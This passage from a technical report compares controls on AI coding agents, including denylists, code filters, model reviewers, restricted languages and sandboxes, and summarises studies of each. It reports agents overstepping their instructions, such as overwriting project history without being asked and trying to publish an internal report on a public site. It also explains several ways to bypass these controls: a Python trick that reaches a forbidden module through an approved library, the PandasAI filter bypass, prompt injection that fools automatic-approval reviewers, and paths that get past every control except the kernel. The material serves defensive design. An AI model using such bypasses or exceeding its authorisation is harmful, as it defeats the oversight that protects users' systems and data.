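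| Model reviewer | The action and the user's request | A model's judgement, guided by written rules | Limits on what the user agreed to, and some deliberate deception |
| Restricted language | The parsed program | A list of permitted operations | Misuse of the permitted operations |

### Command denylists

A command denylist takes minutes to write and works fairly well against accidents. A model that deletes the wrong folder will probably use the standard delete command, which a denylist is likely to include.

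Denylists do much worse against an attacker, who can look for another command with the same effect. The range of 69.0% to 98.6% given earlier comes from *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026). Chen and Lin studied denylists containing 13,332 rules in total, from projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They looked at seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, they assumed its author wanted to block that operation. They called the list fragile if it let through another command with the same effect. The percentage therefore varies with the file operation, although Rashidi's summary attributes the range to the type of bypass.

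Completing a list of blocked commands by hand is impractical. To block file reading on a standard Debian Linux system, the list's author would have to add 217 commands on average. Chen and Lin found that the gaps probably arise because authors overlook less common commands and leave out some versatile ones that the agent needs for ordinary work. Even a list built into Claude Code and maintained by the tool's developers had a gap, which the researchers reported to Anthropic.

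These figures measure the denylist alone. In the products studied, if no rule covers a command, it normally goes to the user or a model reviewer, so a gap in the list doesn't always let the command run. But the study probably missed some bypasses, because it tested only those that a language model generated. It also didn't cover network commands.

### Inspecting the parsed program

Python can turn source code into a syntax tree, in which every import, function call and loop is a separate item. A check can search the tree and reject any program that contains a forbidden item. This is more accurate than searching the text, which could flag the word "delete" in a chart's title as a command.

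The check still depends on names, and a program can reach the same function under more than one name. Suppose a company wants its reports to give the same result every time, so it forbids Python's `random` module. The check refuses any program that imports `random` or calls a function whose name starts with `random`. It allows `charts`, the company's own drawing library. A model writes this program:

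```python
import charts
charts.bar(sales)
print(charts.random.random())
```

The program passes because its only import is `charts` and every library call starts with `charts`. But `charts` imports `random` to choose colours, and Python lets other code reach an imported module through the library that imported it, which is how the last line prints a random number.

The company could forbid `charts.random` too, but another approved library might import the same module. Approving individual functions, such as `charts.bar`, would be safer than approving whole libraries. That takes longer, because someone has to work out which functions the product needs and what each one can do.

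PandasAI, a library that turns questions about a table into Python code and runs it, had the same kind of gap. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that PandasAI filtered the generated code for dangerous operations. NVIDIA's security testers got around the filter by calling functions in unapproved libraries that the approved libraries had imported. An attacker could then word a question so that the application ran commands of their choice.

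Repairing the filter didn't solve the problem. An outside researcher publicly reported a first flaw in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a fix in July. On 20 November, the maintainers confirmed that their changes stopped the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new one that worked despite the changes. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025.

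The maintainers then added a model that checks whether the code is safe, and an optional extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways around the model too. It recommends filtering as an extra layer but treats the sandbox as mandatory. PandasAI is a single case, but its problem is likely to recur wherever a filter has to anticipate every harmful use of a large programming language and its libraries.

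### Security scanners

Security scanners apply many rules at once. Bandit checks Python code for known weaknesses, and Semgrep compares code in many languages with a library of patterns. Some scanners also follow data through a program, so they can flag code that reads a password, encodes it and sends it over the network, even if each step looks harmless alone.

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner of this kind on 2,266 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. The researchers had made 266 of them malicious, mostly by inserting an attack into a harmless skill. The scanner caught 26 of the 28 skills that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed files or changed their permissions. The destructive skills used the same functions as ordinary clean-up scripts, and the scanner had no information about which folders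 the user wanted to keep. Although these samples are small, the scanner would have the same problem in a larger test. It also raised false alarms on a set of 138,133 real skills, giving many of its highest scores to legitimate security tools.

A program that passes a scanner can still have exploitable weaknesses. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three collections built for security research. The scanners flagged 701 and found nothing in the other 654. The researchers then used a language model to look for weaknesses in those 654 programs, and an agent based on the same model to try to exploit each suspected weakness in an isolated container. They counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three of five runs succeeded. They confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 programs, or 12.7% of the 654. Including programs with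 only partial evidence of a weakness raises the total to 95, or 14.5%.

This doesn't mean that one in eight programs would damage the machine that runs it. Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 38 involved poor random numbers or weak password protection, which are part of a separate problem, insecure code. Another 33 involved excessive resource use, which the caps described earlier would contain.

The rate may also be unusual because one collection of deliberately risky programs supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed cases. In a hand-picked collection of more ordinary programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The same model suggested and tested the weaknesses, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. But the agent tested only the weaknesses the model suspected, so the 654 programs could contain others. Pourleyli and colleagues also caution that none of the code came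 from a coding assistant in everyday use.

A scanner is a cheap way for a small team to catch known mistakes, especially in code that will go into a product, but a clean result is weak evidence that a program is safe to run.

### A model as reviewer

Unlike the simpler checks, a model reviewer can assess whether the user asked for the action. The automatic approval mode in Claude Code is the best documented example. File reads, file searches and edits inside the project always skip the reviewer, but most other actions go through it, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

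According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if any of it looks like prompt injection.

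The reviewer then compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions and the user's request. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer's instructions are to judge the script's contents. This helps with scripts that change after a developer has approved them.

The review has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its own staff and on simulated attempts to steal data.

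| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unrequested dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If a developer's agent takes 500 harmless actions in a day, the quick filter alone would wrongly block about 43 of them, and the full process would block 2. But the full process misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

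In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user had never mentioned.

Later results look better. Anthropic reports that the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study from the previous section, while people blocked 13.6%, and that it did no worse over long sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with simulated attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

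Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic approval switched on. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. With the GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about two thirds.

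An independent test produced much less favourable results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks, such as cleaning up branches and restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how precise the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code's automatic mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Some of the dangerous actions never reached the reviewer (see the next section), but the reviewer still missed 70.3% of those it examined.

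The results differ from Anthropic's figures partly because many of the requests were deliberately vague, and the reviewer has most trouble deciding what a user agreed to. Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. The results still suggest that a team shouldn't assume Anthropic's 17% applies to its own work. Anthropic recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

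Attackers can also target the reviewer. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that instructions hidden in an untrusted software project could cause the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex to let the attacker's code run on the user's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the researchers informed both companies, although the finding fell outside their disclosure policies. The article doesn't include a reply from either company.

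The Trajectory Labs results don't refute this finding, because Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against a different model, while a determined attacker can keep adjusting an attack to the product they want to fool. The AI Now Institute concludes that people shouldn't use an agent on untrusted material if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI drew a narrower conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine. He blamed an arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a model reviewer to stop it. His view fits the evidence better, because a sandbox and an egress filter would still limit the damage if the reviewer made a mistake.

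A reviewer can also cover gaps that those controls leave. An egress filter that allows GitHub treats every upload there alike. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether the destination repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the reviewer blocked the attempt.

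### Allowing only safe operations

A restricted language works like an allowlist for code. If the language has no way to open a file or a network connection, nobody has to predict how an attacker might try to do so.

STELP, which Shinde and colleagues developed at the bank Capital One, applies this idea to Python. It works as follows:

1. STELP parses the generated program into a syntax tree.
2. It compares the tree with the permitted parts of Python. The team can restrict functions, packages and the depth of nested loops.
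3. It translates the program into a version in which STELP's own functions carry out each kind of statement.
4. It runs this version one statement at a time and stops at any function call that isn't on the list.
5. It sends calls to outside tools through a separate service, with time limits and automatic retries.

In step 4, the program may have already acted before STELP stops it. In one of the paper's examples, a program makes permitted calls to a search tool and a database before it reaches a forbidden line. If those calls have changed the database, stopping the program doesn't undo the change. A team that uses this method should group database changes into a transaction, which the database can cancel if the program fails.

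To test safety, Shinde and colleagues took 164 simple, harmless programs and had a language model insert problems into copies of them. People then removed the faulty examples, which left 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

STELP also produced the same output as ordinary Python on 361 other programs. Across 262 programs, it added a median delay of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean delay of 4.93 milliseconds, with a worst case of 520 milliseconds.

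These results probably overstate how well STELP would work in a real product. The researchers built its list of permissions from the same safe programs they used in the test, so it is unsurprising that nearly all passed. They also chose the 361 programs for their compatibility with that list. A customer's next request might need a function that nobody had thought to permit. A team can get a fairer estimate by writing its list from half of a sample of past requests and counting how many of the other half fail.

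The perfect blocking score also calls for some caution. Even if real attacks resembled the test, zero failures in 470 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Most of the unsafe programs in the test were blocked because they called a function or imported a package that wasn't on the list, which is the easiest case for this method. Real attackers would also study the list and look for a permitted function to misuse.

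The stronger argument for a restricted language is that its programs can do only what the language allows. Suppose the hosted data-analysis feature accepts only six operations: select columns, filter rows, group, calculate a total or average, sort, and draw a chart. A program made from these operations can't write to the server's files or contact an outside address, whoever asked for it. For that feature, the language removes the risk of host compromise as long as the software that runs the operations has no exploitable flaw. It also removes the risk of exfiltration over the network, though a program could still display any data it can read.

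That protection depends on keeping the list short. A general data library such as pandas can read and write files, so permitting all of pandas would bring back much of the risk. A short list also limits which customer requests will work. Someone who wants a forecast would get an error until the team adds a forecasting function and checks what it can do.

Even a program written in a very small language can waste resources. If the team added an operation that joins two tables, a customer could join two tables of 100,000 rows in which every row in one matches every row in the other, producing 10 billion rows. The program contains no loop, so a check for endless loops wouldn't catch the problem, and the feature would still need a memory cap.

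A coding agent can't work within such limits because it has to install packages, run builds and execute the project's own tests, any of which can run arbitrary code. A narrower version of the idea can still help when an agent uses outside services. Rashidi's survey describes Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming that nobody had tampered with the system. Rashidi also points out that all the enforcement methods in the survey depend on the policy's author being honest, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy.

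### Refusals the model can correct

When a check rejects a program, it can return the reason, and the model can often fix the problem without involving the user. In STELP, a second model turns the technical error into plain advice for the model that wrote the code. When Shinde and colleagues tried this on their test programs, the model repaired 90.2% of them in fewer than two retries. About 8% took more than ten, mostly because the model struggled with the original task.

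This makes a strict check more practical. If a model imports a forbidden package that the program doesn't need, the customer may notice only a short delay while the model rewrites the program. A sandbox can also return an error, but only after the program has started, and the error may give no more detail than "permission denied".

Like other error messages, these explanations can also help a model revise an attack, so the harness should limit the number of attempts. It should also log refusals, since repeated attempts to reach a forbidden function may be the first sign of an attack.

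For the hosted feature, a restricted language is the best choice if customers ask a narrow range of questions. If they need general Python, syntax-tree inspection can catch common mistakes, but the sandbox has to provide the protection. For the coding agent, a model reviewer is more useful, because the agent has broad permissions and the main uncertainty is what the developer wanted. The reviewer suits everyday work inside a sandbox, with a person still approving the few irreversible actions.

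| Control | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-execution code checks | Reduces; a narrow allowed language removes it while the software that runs the language holds | Reduces; a narrow allowed language removes network connections, but the program's own output stays open | Reduces: catches obvious loops and misses others | Reduces: a model reviewer can compare the action with the request, and an allowlist can leave out dangerous operations |

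## Infrastructure controls and code checks compared

A team sets up infrastructure controls, such as sandboxes, egress filters and resource limits, once for an environment, and they apply to any code that runs there. A per-execution code check evaluates each program or command separately. Both can stop some of the same harm, so a team that can afford only one needs to know what each would miss and how much work each creates.

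### What each can inspect

A check made before the run can read the program's text and, in some products, the user's request. A sandbox has neither. It applies its rules later, when the running program asks the kernel for a particular file or connection. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, set out the information available at each point:

| Action | Check before the run | Sandbox during the run |
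|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | The path the code names | The file that path leads to |
| Writing a file | The path the code names | Whether the code may write at that location |
| Sending a web request | The service's name and the content of the request | The network destination |
| Running a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections the command tries to use |

A sandbox has better information about files than a code check does, because names can mislead. In the earlier case of the 48,218 deleted files, a check that read only the script would have found the names of test folders, while a sandbox would have applied its write rules to the original files the links pointed to. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many recent flaws in coding agents to this gap, in which a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to something else.

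A code check can read what a web request contains, while a network rule can normally use only the request's destination.

### Fifteen paths for an action

A check can only stop actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight control placements, including one with no control. For each pair of path and placement, they worked out whether the action would pass through the control. The table leaves out any path that a placement covers only in some set-ups.

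| Placement | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Tool gateway (a program between the harness and its tool servers) | 1 | The content of tool requests sent through it |
| Tool gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1, and the block closes another | The same |
| Tool gateway that also carries local tool traffic, with direct connections blocked | 3, and the block closes another | The same |
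| The harness's permission system | 5 | The tool's name, its inputs and the session |
| The harness's permission system and a tool gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| A policy engine inside the harness | 5 | The tool's inputs |
| The kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each process |

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system doesn't cover any more paths. The gateway can examine some tool requests more closely, but those requests already pass through the harness.

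Five of the 15 paths get past every placement except the kernel:

- A tool running inside the harness opens a file or a connection itself.
- The code contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts for it or passes the request on.
- The agent hands a task to a scheduler or another background service, which runs it later.
- An approved command leaves a process running after it returns.
- A tool server sends a request back into the harness.

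A developer might approve a command that starts a test server. The harness checks that command once and doesn't check what the server does an hour later. If the server started inside a sandbox, the sandbox's rules still apply to it. However, a control placed in the kernel misses tools whose effects stay in the harness's memory, and it covers scheduled tasks only if it also monitors the place where they eventually run.

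The independent test of Claude Code's automatic mode, described in the previous section, shows how much a gap in coverage can matter. Overall, 81.0% of dangerous actions got through, while the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it checked. If every action that skipped the reviewer went ahead, these figures imply that about 36% of dangerous actions skipped it. One likely route is edits to files inside the project, which are exempt from review.

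### What a kernel control covered in practice

In principle, a control in the kernel could cover 13 paths. To see what real products cover, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through each placement, with no model involved. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so they didn't have to trust each product's own log.

The test of the kernel placement used ActPlane, which enforces rules on agents from inside the Linux kernel. ActPlane allowed six of the 15 actions, denied one and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no hook (a point where it can intercept an operation) that covered them. The eighth miss was a network message of a type it didn't intercept.

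By contrast, the harness's permission system checked the seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened connections or read credentials. On these figures, the two controls together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Nobody tested that combination, but the result supports pairing a control in the harness with one in the kernel instead of buying two that work at the same point.

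The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table above is based on analysis, not tests. Toyoda and colleagues listed the paths in discussion with two AI models, and the list may be incomplete. They also counted an action as checked if it passed through the control, whether or not the control made the right decision, so a gateway that allowed everything would score as well as a carefully configured one.

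The results are not a good reason for a small team to install a specialised kernel monitor. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. An ordinary sandbox also relies on the kernel and is much easier to run.

An infrastructure control can also stop an action that no check has examined. In the runs with both a tool gateway and a block on direct connections, there were two attempts to reach the network without going through the gateway. Both failed because the environment had no other route. The block doesn't depend on recognising an action or judging whether it is harmful, so it would also have worked on an attack that nobody had thought of.

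### Making the right decision

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different checks classify the actions that reach them, using 132 attack cases and 120 harmless coding actions.

A filter that searched for forbidden patterns blocked 43.9% of the attacks and none of the harmless actions. A model reviewer blocked every attack but was useless in practice because it also refused 98.3% of the harmless actions. The researchers' own system, which applies fixed rules to the files, processes and connections an action would use, blocked 93.9% of the attacks and none of the harmless actions.

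This test used a small, locally run model as the reviewer, so its result is weak evidence about stronger reviewers. Anthropic's two-stage reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own test. The pattern filter's score is more likely to apply in other settings, since it is consistent with the earlier findings on denylists.

The system with fixed rules combines features of infrastructure controls and code checks. It evaluates every action, like a code check, but applies its rules to the actual file or connection, like a sandbox. This probably explains much of its advantage over the pattern filter.

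Hegelich and colleagues also tried 12 multi-step attacks in which each step could look harmless alone. A policy that checked each action separately missed four of them, even with an idealised version of the rules. A cruder rule, which locked the agent down after it had read untrusted material, blocked 83.3% of the 12 harmless jobs. The researchers' system, which recorded where data in the workspace had come from, stopped all 12 attacks and blocked none of the harmless jobs, though both samples are small.

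### Removing one control at a time

A more direct way to measure a control is to run attacks against a full set of defences, then remove that control and repeat the attacks. The number of attacks that newly succeed is the control's marginal value in that test, meaning what it adds to the other defences.

Commey's system for coding agents on a Mac runs the agent in a sandbox, where it can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker. The broker works out which file or program each request really refers to, applies a policy and holds sensitive requests for a person to approve. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox.

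Commey wrote 74 attacks, including copies of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. With every defence in place, two succeeded, the broker held 14 for approval, and the system blocked the other 58. The table shows what happened when Commey removed particular defences.

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human approval | 18 |
| The sandbox around the agent | 10 |
| File rules inside the sandbox for programs | 7 |
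| The sandbox for programs and the repository guard, together | 5 |
| Working out which file a name refers to | 5 |
| Strict egress rules | 3 |
| The sandbox for programs alone | 2 |
| The repository guard alone | 1 |

The repository guard restricts what Git, the version-control program, may do. Removing it let one attack through, removing the sandbox for programs let two through, and removing both let five through. Two of those five attacks got through only when both defences were missing, so a team that tested its controls by removing only one at a time would underestimate both.

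Human approval had the largest effect of any single control, but the experiment didn't measure how well people review requests. No reviewer acted on the attacks that the broker held, so Commey counted them as stopped. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests, like the testers in Anthropic's study, about 12 of the 14 held attacks would have gone ahead. Reviewers might do better with this system because it shows them the actual target of a request rather than a misleading name. The 18 attacks show that approval was in the right place to stop them if a reviewer refused the requests.

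Commey also tested simpler defences, starting with an allowlist of tools and commands. Against the allowlist, 66 of the 74 attacks succeeded. Adding a sandbox for commands, modelled on the ones in current coding agents, reduced that to 56. All eight attacks that left a file for another program to run later still succeeded, which supports the earlier advice to protect such files with specific write rules.

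The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and four of seven longer workflows, while the allowlist with the simpler sandbox completed all of them. The failures included a build that needed to start other processes, which coding agents do constantly. A small team would probably have to relax the rule against starting processes and accept some of the risk it removes.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured a much larger effect from sandboxing. Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a sensitive action can't also approve it. In Jing's system, a policy gate checks each action the agent proposes, and a separate program carries out the approved ones. The table shows how many of 117 attempts to bypass the rules succeeded as Jing added defences.

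| Defences in place | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The full policy gate | 30.8% |
| The full policy gate and the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% |

The last row comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox, so Jing also ran 94 attempts on the real one. Of these, 88 gave usable results both with the sandbox and its approval layer switched on and with both switched off. Switching them off changed 45 of the 88 from refused to executed, and none the reverse.

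Jing removed the sandbox and the approval layer together, so the paired test can't separate their effects. The sandbox probably accounted for most of the combined effect, because with both switched on, 57 of the 94 attempts failed with a genuine refusal from the tools or the shell, while only four failed at the approval layer.

In the real test, five of the 66 attempts that properly tested the sandbox succeeded (7.6%), almost the same rate as in the simulation. However, none of them were among the five that the simulation had predicted would succeed. One successful attempt deleted a file outside the workspace on a different disk volume, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. A team can look for this kind of gap by placing a dummy file on each drive and trying both to change and to delete it from inside the sandbox.

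Removing the sandbox for programs let only two more attacks succeed in Commey's test, compared with 45 of 88 in Jing's. The results are compatible because Commey's broker had already worked out the real target of each request and applied detailed rules, leaving little for that sandbox to catch. Jing's gate missed many disguised commands, and Jing had chosen these attempts because they were disguised. A sandbox therefore adds most where the checks in front of it are weak, as they are likely to be in a small team's first version.

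### When the destination is approved

Singh and Srinivasa tested the gap an allowlist leaves at approved destinations, using a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report. In the attack runs, the project contained hidden instructions for the agent to do something harmful, such as including a secret in the upload or changing a protected file.

Two sets of trials, one of 110 and one of 300, each compared five arrangements. The check covered the agent's proposed actions, including the destination of a request but not its content. The strict sandbox had no network access. In the last two arrangements, a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent.

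| Arrangement | Attack runs with harm (110-run set) | Attack runs with harm (300-run set) | Ordinary tasks completed (110-run set) | Ordinary tasks completed (300-run set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Check only | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
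| The same, with a search for known secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The strict sandbox had no harmful runs, but every ordinary task that needed to upload something failed. All the tasks that stayed on the machine succeeded, so how much useful work is lost depends on how many tasks need the network. A hosted data-analysis feature that only reads an uploaded spreadsheet might lose nothing, while an agent that has to report its results would lose an essential function.

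Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored every upload, but it also delivered secrets to the approved service. The check had access to the content of each request but didn't use it. Searching the content for known secrets helped, but the search matched only whole lines from the file containing them, so one attack got past it by sending part of a line.

A stricter content rule can work if the agent's messages are predictable. In a follow-up of 12 runs, Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that allowed only four exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because their line breaks were in the wrong format. They then changed the rule to accept harmless differences in format. In four more runs, the new version blocked both attacks and delivered both uploads. A small team could write a similar rule for a status report with a few fixed fields,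 but writing one for free text or source code would be much harder.

The researchers repeated the comparison with existing products in 80 runs. OpenShell, a sandbox, had no harmful results in 12 attack runs. SafeAgents, which checks an agent's proposed actions, had four harmful results in the eight attack runs that produced a valid score. Using both, without sending requests from outside, gave no visible improvement over OpenShell alone.

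Twelve of the 80 runs had no valid score because the model reviewer in SafeAgents returned no usable verdict, and SafeAgents then blocked the action. The reviewer had reached its 256-token limit while still reasoning. When the researchers replayed the same requests with a 2,048-token limit, it returned a verdict every time. A team that uses a model as a check should count such errors separately, because otherwise it can mistake a broken reviewer for a very cautious one.

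All these trials used one small set of tasks, one local model and attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. Zero harmful runs in 36 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, and zero in 14 with up to about 19%. The strict sandbox's result also partly reflects a few simple checks in the harness, which refused some actions before they reached the sandbox. The evidence on lost uploads is firmer, since code with no network access can't upload anything.

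### Set-up time and false alarms

Infrastructure controls mostly take time to set up, while code checks add a small burden to every run. Most of that burden is staff time, because the delays are usually too short to notice. Hegelich and colleagues measured about 0.03 milliseconds for a decision by fixed rules and 142 milliseconds for one by their model reviewer. Infrastructure controls can slow programs too. In Commey's system, a short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0.

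Model reviewers also cost money. Jing used three hosted models to decide whether actions should go ahead and paid an average of $0.22 per decision, which would come to about $7,000 over 32,000 runs. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. When Jing repeated the same case five times, the models' answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

A check's false alarms usually cost more than the computing it uses. If a check wrongly stops 2% of runs and somebody spends 3 minutes on each false alarm, the false alarms take an average of 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 seconds of staff time per run.

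Now suppose a sandbox would avoid those alarms but take four more 8-hour days to set up than the check. Four days is 115,200 seconds. The break-even point is the extra set-up time divided by the staff time saved on each run:

115,200 / 3.6 = 32,000 runs

A hosted feature with 1,000 runs a day would reach that point in 32 days. One developer whose agent runs 60 commands a day would take about 533 working days, or nearly two and a half years. A team of ten such developers sharing one set-up would take about 53.

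The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table shows the result for the 2% rate in the example and the two rates Anthropic measured for its reviewer, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| False-alarm rate | Staff time per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (both stages of Anthropic's reviewer) | 0.72 seconds | 160,000 |
| 2% (the example) | 3.6 seconds | 32,000 |
| 8.5% (Anthropic's quick filter alone) | 15.3 seconds | About 7,500 |

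If the model could fix nine in ten refused programs itself, roughly the rate in the STELP test, staff would handle only the remaining tenth. Average staff time would fall to 0.36 seconds per run, and the sandbox would take 320,000 runs to break even.

The example optimistically assumes that the sandbox never refuses legitimate work. Jing's sandbox refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), while the policy gate refused none. If a sandbox wrongly refused 1% of runs and each refusal also took 3 minutes, the saving would halve and the break-even point would double to 64,000 runs. At 2% or more, the sandbox would never save enough time to make up for its set-up.

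But a sandbox's mistakes are often easier to fix permanently. Jing traced the six refusals to a single mismatch, in which the gate allowed work in folders where the sandbox blocked writing. One change to the settings could prevent this from recurring. A model reviewer's false alarms are harder to remove because they depend on how it interprets each new request.

Infrastructure also needs maintenance, such as installing patches and updating the allowlist. In the example, the check's false alarms take up an hour of staff time per 1,000 runs. If maintenance takes an hour a month, it alone would take more staff time than the false alarms when there are fewer than 1,000 runs a month.

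These figures compare only labour, and the two options don't give equal protection. If a sandbox prevents one serious host compromise, it can be worth four days of work long before 32,000 runs. The calculation is most useful for comparing controls that would stop roughly the same harm.

### Tests written by a defence's own builders

None of these experiments is an independent comparison of infrastructure controls and code checks. Rashidi found the same problem across the field. His survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of the 11 tests its method against the other kind on a shared set of attacks. The papers generally report how well a defence stops attacks that its own developers built.

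When builders test their own system, any attack that none of them has thought of will be missing from both the defences and the tests. While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the system that the existing attacks had not detected. Commey fixed all eight before the final evaluation, so the published score describes the repaired system. Commey also reports that extending the tests kept revealing new problems.

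Repairing a defence and then testing it on the same attacks inflates the score. Hegelich and colleagues' system blocked 93.9% of attacks at first and 100% after they corrected it. The 93.9% figure is a better guide to how the system would handle new attacks, although they wrote the test attacks themselves.

The choice of attacks also determines how valuable each control appears. Ten of Commey's 74 attacks bypassed the broker, and removing the sandbox around the agent let exactly those ten succeed. With 20 such attacks, the sandbox would probably have appeared twice as valuable in the same system. The counts of 18 test attacks for approval and three for egress rules therefore don't prove that approval is worth six times as much, because nobody knows how often each kind of attack occurs in practice.

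The findings with a clear mechanism are more reliable because they don't depend on how many attacks of each kind a researcher wrote. Agents can act through paths that a gateway doesn't cover, a destination rule doesn't examine content, and two overlapping controls can make each other look less useful.

A small team can get better evidence about its own product by running the same set of tests against every control it is considering. The tests could use dummy files and fake credentials, with one or two cases for each path in the product. Ideally, someone who didn't build the defences should write the tests. They should also include ordinary jobs from the past month, because otherwise a control that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

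### Which to choose for each class

Infrastructure controls are the better first choice against host compromise. A sandbox applies its rules to what a program does, even if the code is disguised. In Jing's partly simulated test, the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that got past the policy gate. A code check can add a warning when code tries to change a file that another program will run later.

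If the agent doesn't need the network, cutting off its access prevents exfiltration more simply and reliably than inspecting its messages. An agent that does need the network should first be restricted to an allowlist of approved services. A content check on messages to those services is also worth adding, especially if the messages have a fixed format.

Resource exhaustion still needs caps, for the reasons given earlier, although the experiments in this section hardly tested it.

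Whenever code needs a permission that it could misuse, checks work better than infrastructure controls against harmful authorised actions, because a model reviewer or a person can compare the action with the request.

| Vulnerability class | Better first choice | What the other kind can add |
|---|---|---|
| Host compromise | Infrastructure: a sandbox with rules for files that run later | A warning about suspicious changes to files |
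| Exfiltration | Infrastructure: no network, or an allowlist | Inspection of what goes to approved services |
| Resource exhaustion | Infrastructure: resource limits | An early refusal of obvious loops |
| Harmful authorised action | Checks: a model reviewer, or a person for irreversible actions | Narrower permissions, where the product can do without them |

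## Ranking the controls under a budget

A team that knows the best first control for each class may not have time to set them all up. Several organisations have published priorities that help it choose, and a short calculation can adapt these priorities to a product's risks and costs.

### Published priorities

The clearest order comes from the red team at NVIDIA, a group that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its January 2026 guidance for coding agents makes three controls mandatory: egress restriction, a block on writing outside the workspace, and a block on changing the agent's configuration files anywhere. It recommends six more:

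- block reading outside the workspace
- run the whole code editor inside the sandbox
- give the sandbox its own kernel
- ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules
- keep credentials outside the sandbox and inject them into requests
- clear out old sandboxes so that code and secrets don't build up in them

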